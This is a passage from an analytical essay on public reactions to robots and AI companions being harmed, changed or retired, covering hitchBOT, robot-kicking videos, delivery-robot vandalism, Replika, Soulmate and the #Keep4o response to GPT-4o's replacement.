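The public response is better documented. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fans demand justice for hitchBOT, 'killed' after only two weeks in US* (2015) describes many tributes on social media. Some people apologised to the robot itself, and one message in Grantland's *Rest in Pieces, HitchBOT* begins "On behalf of the rest of us Philadelphians, we apologize".

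People normally apologise to whoever they think was wronged, so these messages seem to treat hitchBOT as something that can be wronged. But a human wrote the posts on hitchBOT's Twitter account, so anyone who apologised there was also writing to the robot's creators. The Philadelphian was probably also embarrassed about the city.

*How do we feel when a robot dies?* (Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 63,632 tweets that mentioned hitchBOT's account, most of them posted after the attack on the robot. After the attack, words associated with anger became 4.7 times as common, words associated with disgust 3.8 times and words associated with sadness 3.6 times. Zeller and another of the researchers had created hitchBOT.

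The researchers also listed the most frequent strongly negative words, which included "murder" (413 times) and "kill" (360). They think the emotion was too intense for a simple case of property damage. But forms of "destroy" appear 3,634 times in their list, compared with 3,322 for words about dying and killing. Those 3,322 include 1,477 uses of "demise", a word people also use about magazines and shops. Many users therefore chose words that suit an object. The method also counts words without regard to context. For example, words associated with trust became slightly more common after the attack, partly because people wrote sarcastically about the "city of brotherly love".

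A minority of the tweets celebrated. One attributed a personality to hitchBOT without sympathizing with it, calling it "a smug bastard" that deserved to die. Other tweets mourned it only as a science experiment. People can evidently describe a robot as a person without thinking it matters morally, and an older study that Fraser and colleagues cite supports this. In 3,119 forum posts about AIBO, a robot dog, most users described it as lifelike in some way or credited it with mental states, but only 12% expressed the view that it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated. The users were chatting rather than answering a question about rights, so the other 88% may not have considered the matter.

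### The kicking videos

Also in 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which someone kicks Spot, its dog-like robot, to show how well it keeps its balance. In another video, a man shoves the humanoid Atlas with a hockey stick. Viewers complained on Twitter, and one wrote "Poor Spot!" The animal rights organisation PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

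*I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 160 people each watched one of five videos. Two showed Spot or Atlas displaying its abilities, two showed a human hurting one of them, and the fifth showed a Roomba. Tweets can't show how many viewers felt sorry for Spot, laughed or didn't care, and this study doesn't either, because despite its title it didn't sample or code any YouTube comments.

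Viewers rated the human's behaviour from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The average was 3.13 for hurting Atlas and 3.91 for hurting Spot, close to the midpoint of 4. The standard deviation for Spot was 1.44, so viewers weren't split between outrage and delight. The people who protested on Twitter were probably those who minded most, but they may have been reacting to a different clip, and such footage was more familiar by 2020.

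Participants who saw a human hurt Atlas thought it deserved more compassion and protection than those who saw it unharmed. Participants who watched Spot showed no such difference. Harm didn't lead viewers to see more mind in either robot, and they considered Spot less conscious in the video where a human hurt it. That may have little to do with harm, since Spot opens a door in the other video, which is impressive for a dog-shaped robot.

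Küster and his co-authors conclude that people can want to protect a robot without thinking it especially conscious. They see this as support for the relational view, which Gunkel defends. The evidence is weak because each video had only about 30 viewers and the videos differed in more than the harm they showed.

### Victim, property or stand-in for a company?

Delivery robots have since given people many more chances to mistreat machines. About 5,000 operate in the United States, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026). The article describes how Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, set a toppled robot back on its wheels and three hours later found a man kicking it. When Gonzalez tried to stop him, the man crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes, said "You suck" and kicked it again.

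Gonzalez treated the robot as one might treat a victim, though he may simply dislike vandalism. The attacker spoke to the robot as if it could be insulted, but he may not have believed that, since people also lose their tempers with vending machines.

Other attackers seem to treat robots as stand-ins for the companies that own them. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". A passer-by in Washington State refused to press a crossing button for a robot and shouted that machines take people's jobs, according to Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* (2026). Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councillor, told The Business Times that people feel left behind and that these robots are the closest many of them get to AI companies outside the internet.

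Some people treat the robots as things to play with or steal from. Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE* reports that in Philadelphia in March 2026, one person sat on a robot and others kicked one until it fell over, then put it back on its wheels. Someone who hated robots or their owners would be unlikely to set it upright again. Avride, the manufacturer, says that people in a new area often "test" how its robots react. Avride has a commercial reason to attribute the behaviour to curiosity rather than hatred, but curiosity is a plausible explanation in this case.

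The attacker may also want an audience. Aktuálně.cz's *Roboti rozvážejí jídlo, lidé je kopou. Amerika zkouší, zda spolu dokážou žít* reports that Lindsay Ouellette's dissertation found that the prospect of gaining something was a stronger reason for kicking a robot than the wish to punish it. Human features alone didn't make people more willing to spare the robots, which suggests that the eyes and names, such as Deja, that Serve Robotics gives its robots may not be enough to soften people's reactions.

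One TikTok account that posts videos of such attacks has the motto "Putting robots in their place since 2022". Futurism's *Invasion of Food Delivery Robots is Driving People to Vandalism and Theft* quotes the owner's caption for a video of a robot with its siren wailing: "Listen to him scream. No one respects him". The joke treats the robot as something that can lose respect, but people don't have to believe that to make the joke or laugh at it.

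Attacks on other machines raise the same question. In 2024, someone burned a driverless Waymo car to the ground. San Francisco residents knocked over a security robot and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter used it to monitor homeless people. Those residents had an obvious grievance against the shelter. Popular Science also quotes the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who thinks people may ostracise robots as members of an out-group. If so, people target the robot itself, not only as a stand-in for its owner. Someone who kicks a robot may have several of these motives at once, and the footage rarely shows which matters most.

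Attacks are also rarer than the videos suggest. Serve's chief executive says incidents affect fewer than 1% of 100,000 trips. Lautier reports in *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue* that Kiwibot's robots in Berkeley were vandalized 1,600 times in 80,000 deliveries, or 2%. A robot may pass dozens of people on each trip, so the share of passers-by who attack one must be much smaller.

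### Companions that changed overnight

The closest real parallels to the stories about corrupted information involve chatbots. Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half its users consider their companion a romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play worldwide, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users called them "hollow" and "lobotomized".

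De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. Users were also posting far more overall, so the negative share rose less sharply, from about a quarter to well over a third. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users connected their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40, users described their Replika as lost, although the app still answered.

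In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion and rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold, but 39 if users could restore the old version. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users regard the cold companion as a different individual. If people thought of robots the same way, rewriting a robot's personality could seem to them like getting rid of it.

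The companion app Soulmate shut down later in 2023, after giving users a few days to say goodbye. Banks questioned 58 of them for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

The largest protest concerned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that many people treated as a companion. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and during the launch demonstration asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users objected, and OpenAI brought the model back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

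*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

### Grief for oneself and concern for the machine

The plea in Lai's title describes the model as something that could be killed and gives the user's reason for wanting it alive, which is that it still feels human. Many of the posts combine these two elements. Someone who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" was mourning a particular companion, but it is unclear whether the writer worried about Rui or about being without him. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning over a lost bond and asked to have the earlier model back as an option, a request that concerns the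 user's own needs.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could be counted in up to two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
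| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |
| Other | 2% |

No category covers the model's own interests. Wu developed the categories by reading samples of the posts, so the argument that OpenAI was wronging GPT-4o can't have been very prominent. Some posts making that argument may be counted under "other" reasons or under social ethics, which includes human–AI relationships. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to code the posts, and it may have missed subtler expressions of concern.

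In these posts, users claim rights for themselves. One told OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This fits the surveys, in which people resist giving rights to machines, although someone demanding a refund or a choice of models has no particular reason to mention the machine's rights.

Questionnaires about mourning have a similar bias. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how far they agreed that they would mourn the loss of various things and that their lives would have less meaning afterwards. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both statements are about the user's own loss, so agreeing with them isn't evidence that users don't care what happens to Replika. People who would mourn a dog usually also care what happens to the dog, and these questions wouldn't measure that either.

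There are some signs of such concern. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes research on "role-taking", in which Replika users felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to attend to. In July 2026, new Chinese rules led two large chatbot services to drop their companion features. Sixth Tone interviewed a user called Li, who saw her companion as a complete person with his own preferences, pride and hidden vulnerabilities. Perhaps the clearest case is a #Keep4o post that asked people not to hate GPT-5, saying OpenAI's greed wasn't its fault. The user hadn't lost GPT-5 and apparently didn't want it, but still defended it from unfair blame.

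A survey could separate the two motives by asking users whether they would rather the company keep their old companion running somewhere they can never contact it, or delete it and give them a perfect imitation. People who mainly grieve for themselves should prefer the imitation.

These cases are only partly relevant to robots. Chatbot users had often confided in their companions for months, whereas Banks's writers had watched Ray for a few minutes at most. People do mourn machines with bodies, and some owners in Japan have held Buddhist funerals for robot dogs that broke down permanently. But a robot that loses its memories still has a familiar body, and nobody knows whether that would comfort its owner or make the change more upsetting.

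### Which imagined acts have really happened

Much of what Banks's writers imagined resembles real incidents. *If humans bully robots there will be dire consequences* (Smith, 2019) includes several in a list of attacks, and *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* (Jacobs) describes a milder one.

| What humans do to Ray in the stories | A recorded case |
|---|---|
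| Break or dismember it | Someone destroyed hitchBOT |
| Cover its face so that it can't see | People threw a tarpaulin over a security robot and smeared barbecue sauce on its lenses (Smith) |
| Cover it with graffiti or filth | Vandals wrote on robots in Sheffield and covered one in Los Angeles with excrement (Lautier) |
| Post a video of its destruction | A group of influencers did so with a delivery robot (Lautier) |
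| Get it to say something racist | Twitter users did so with the chatbot Tay in less than a day (Smith) |
| Keep it out of a place | Over 3,000 Chicagoans signed a petition to ban delivery robots (Jacobs) |
| Replace it with something better | OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 |

Microsoft launched and withdrew Tay in 2016. Fraser and colleagues cite a study of how people reacted, which found that most saw Tay as either a helpless victim of human behaviour or a threat. The degradation prompt given to Banks's writers did not allow them to present a robot as a threat.

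Other imagined acts, such as voiding a robot's warranty, giving away its secrets or locking it in a box to keep it pure, don't appear in these reports. Some may happen unnoticed because they leave no visible damage to film, as when someone breaks a promise to a robot.

When people on the street complain about robots and work, they are worried about the human couriers, not about robots being forced to work. Avride's robots in Philadelphia make deliveries from ten in the morning until ten at night, which a writer could easily have turned into a story about oppression.

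Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o changed or disappeared because of decisions by the companies that ran them, and users directed much of their anger at those companies. The stories mostly lack this kind of perpetrator. Ray's typical wrongdoer is a stranger, a false friend or a bad boss.
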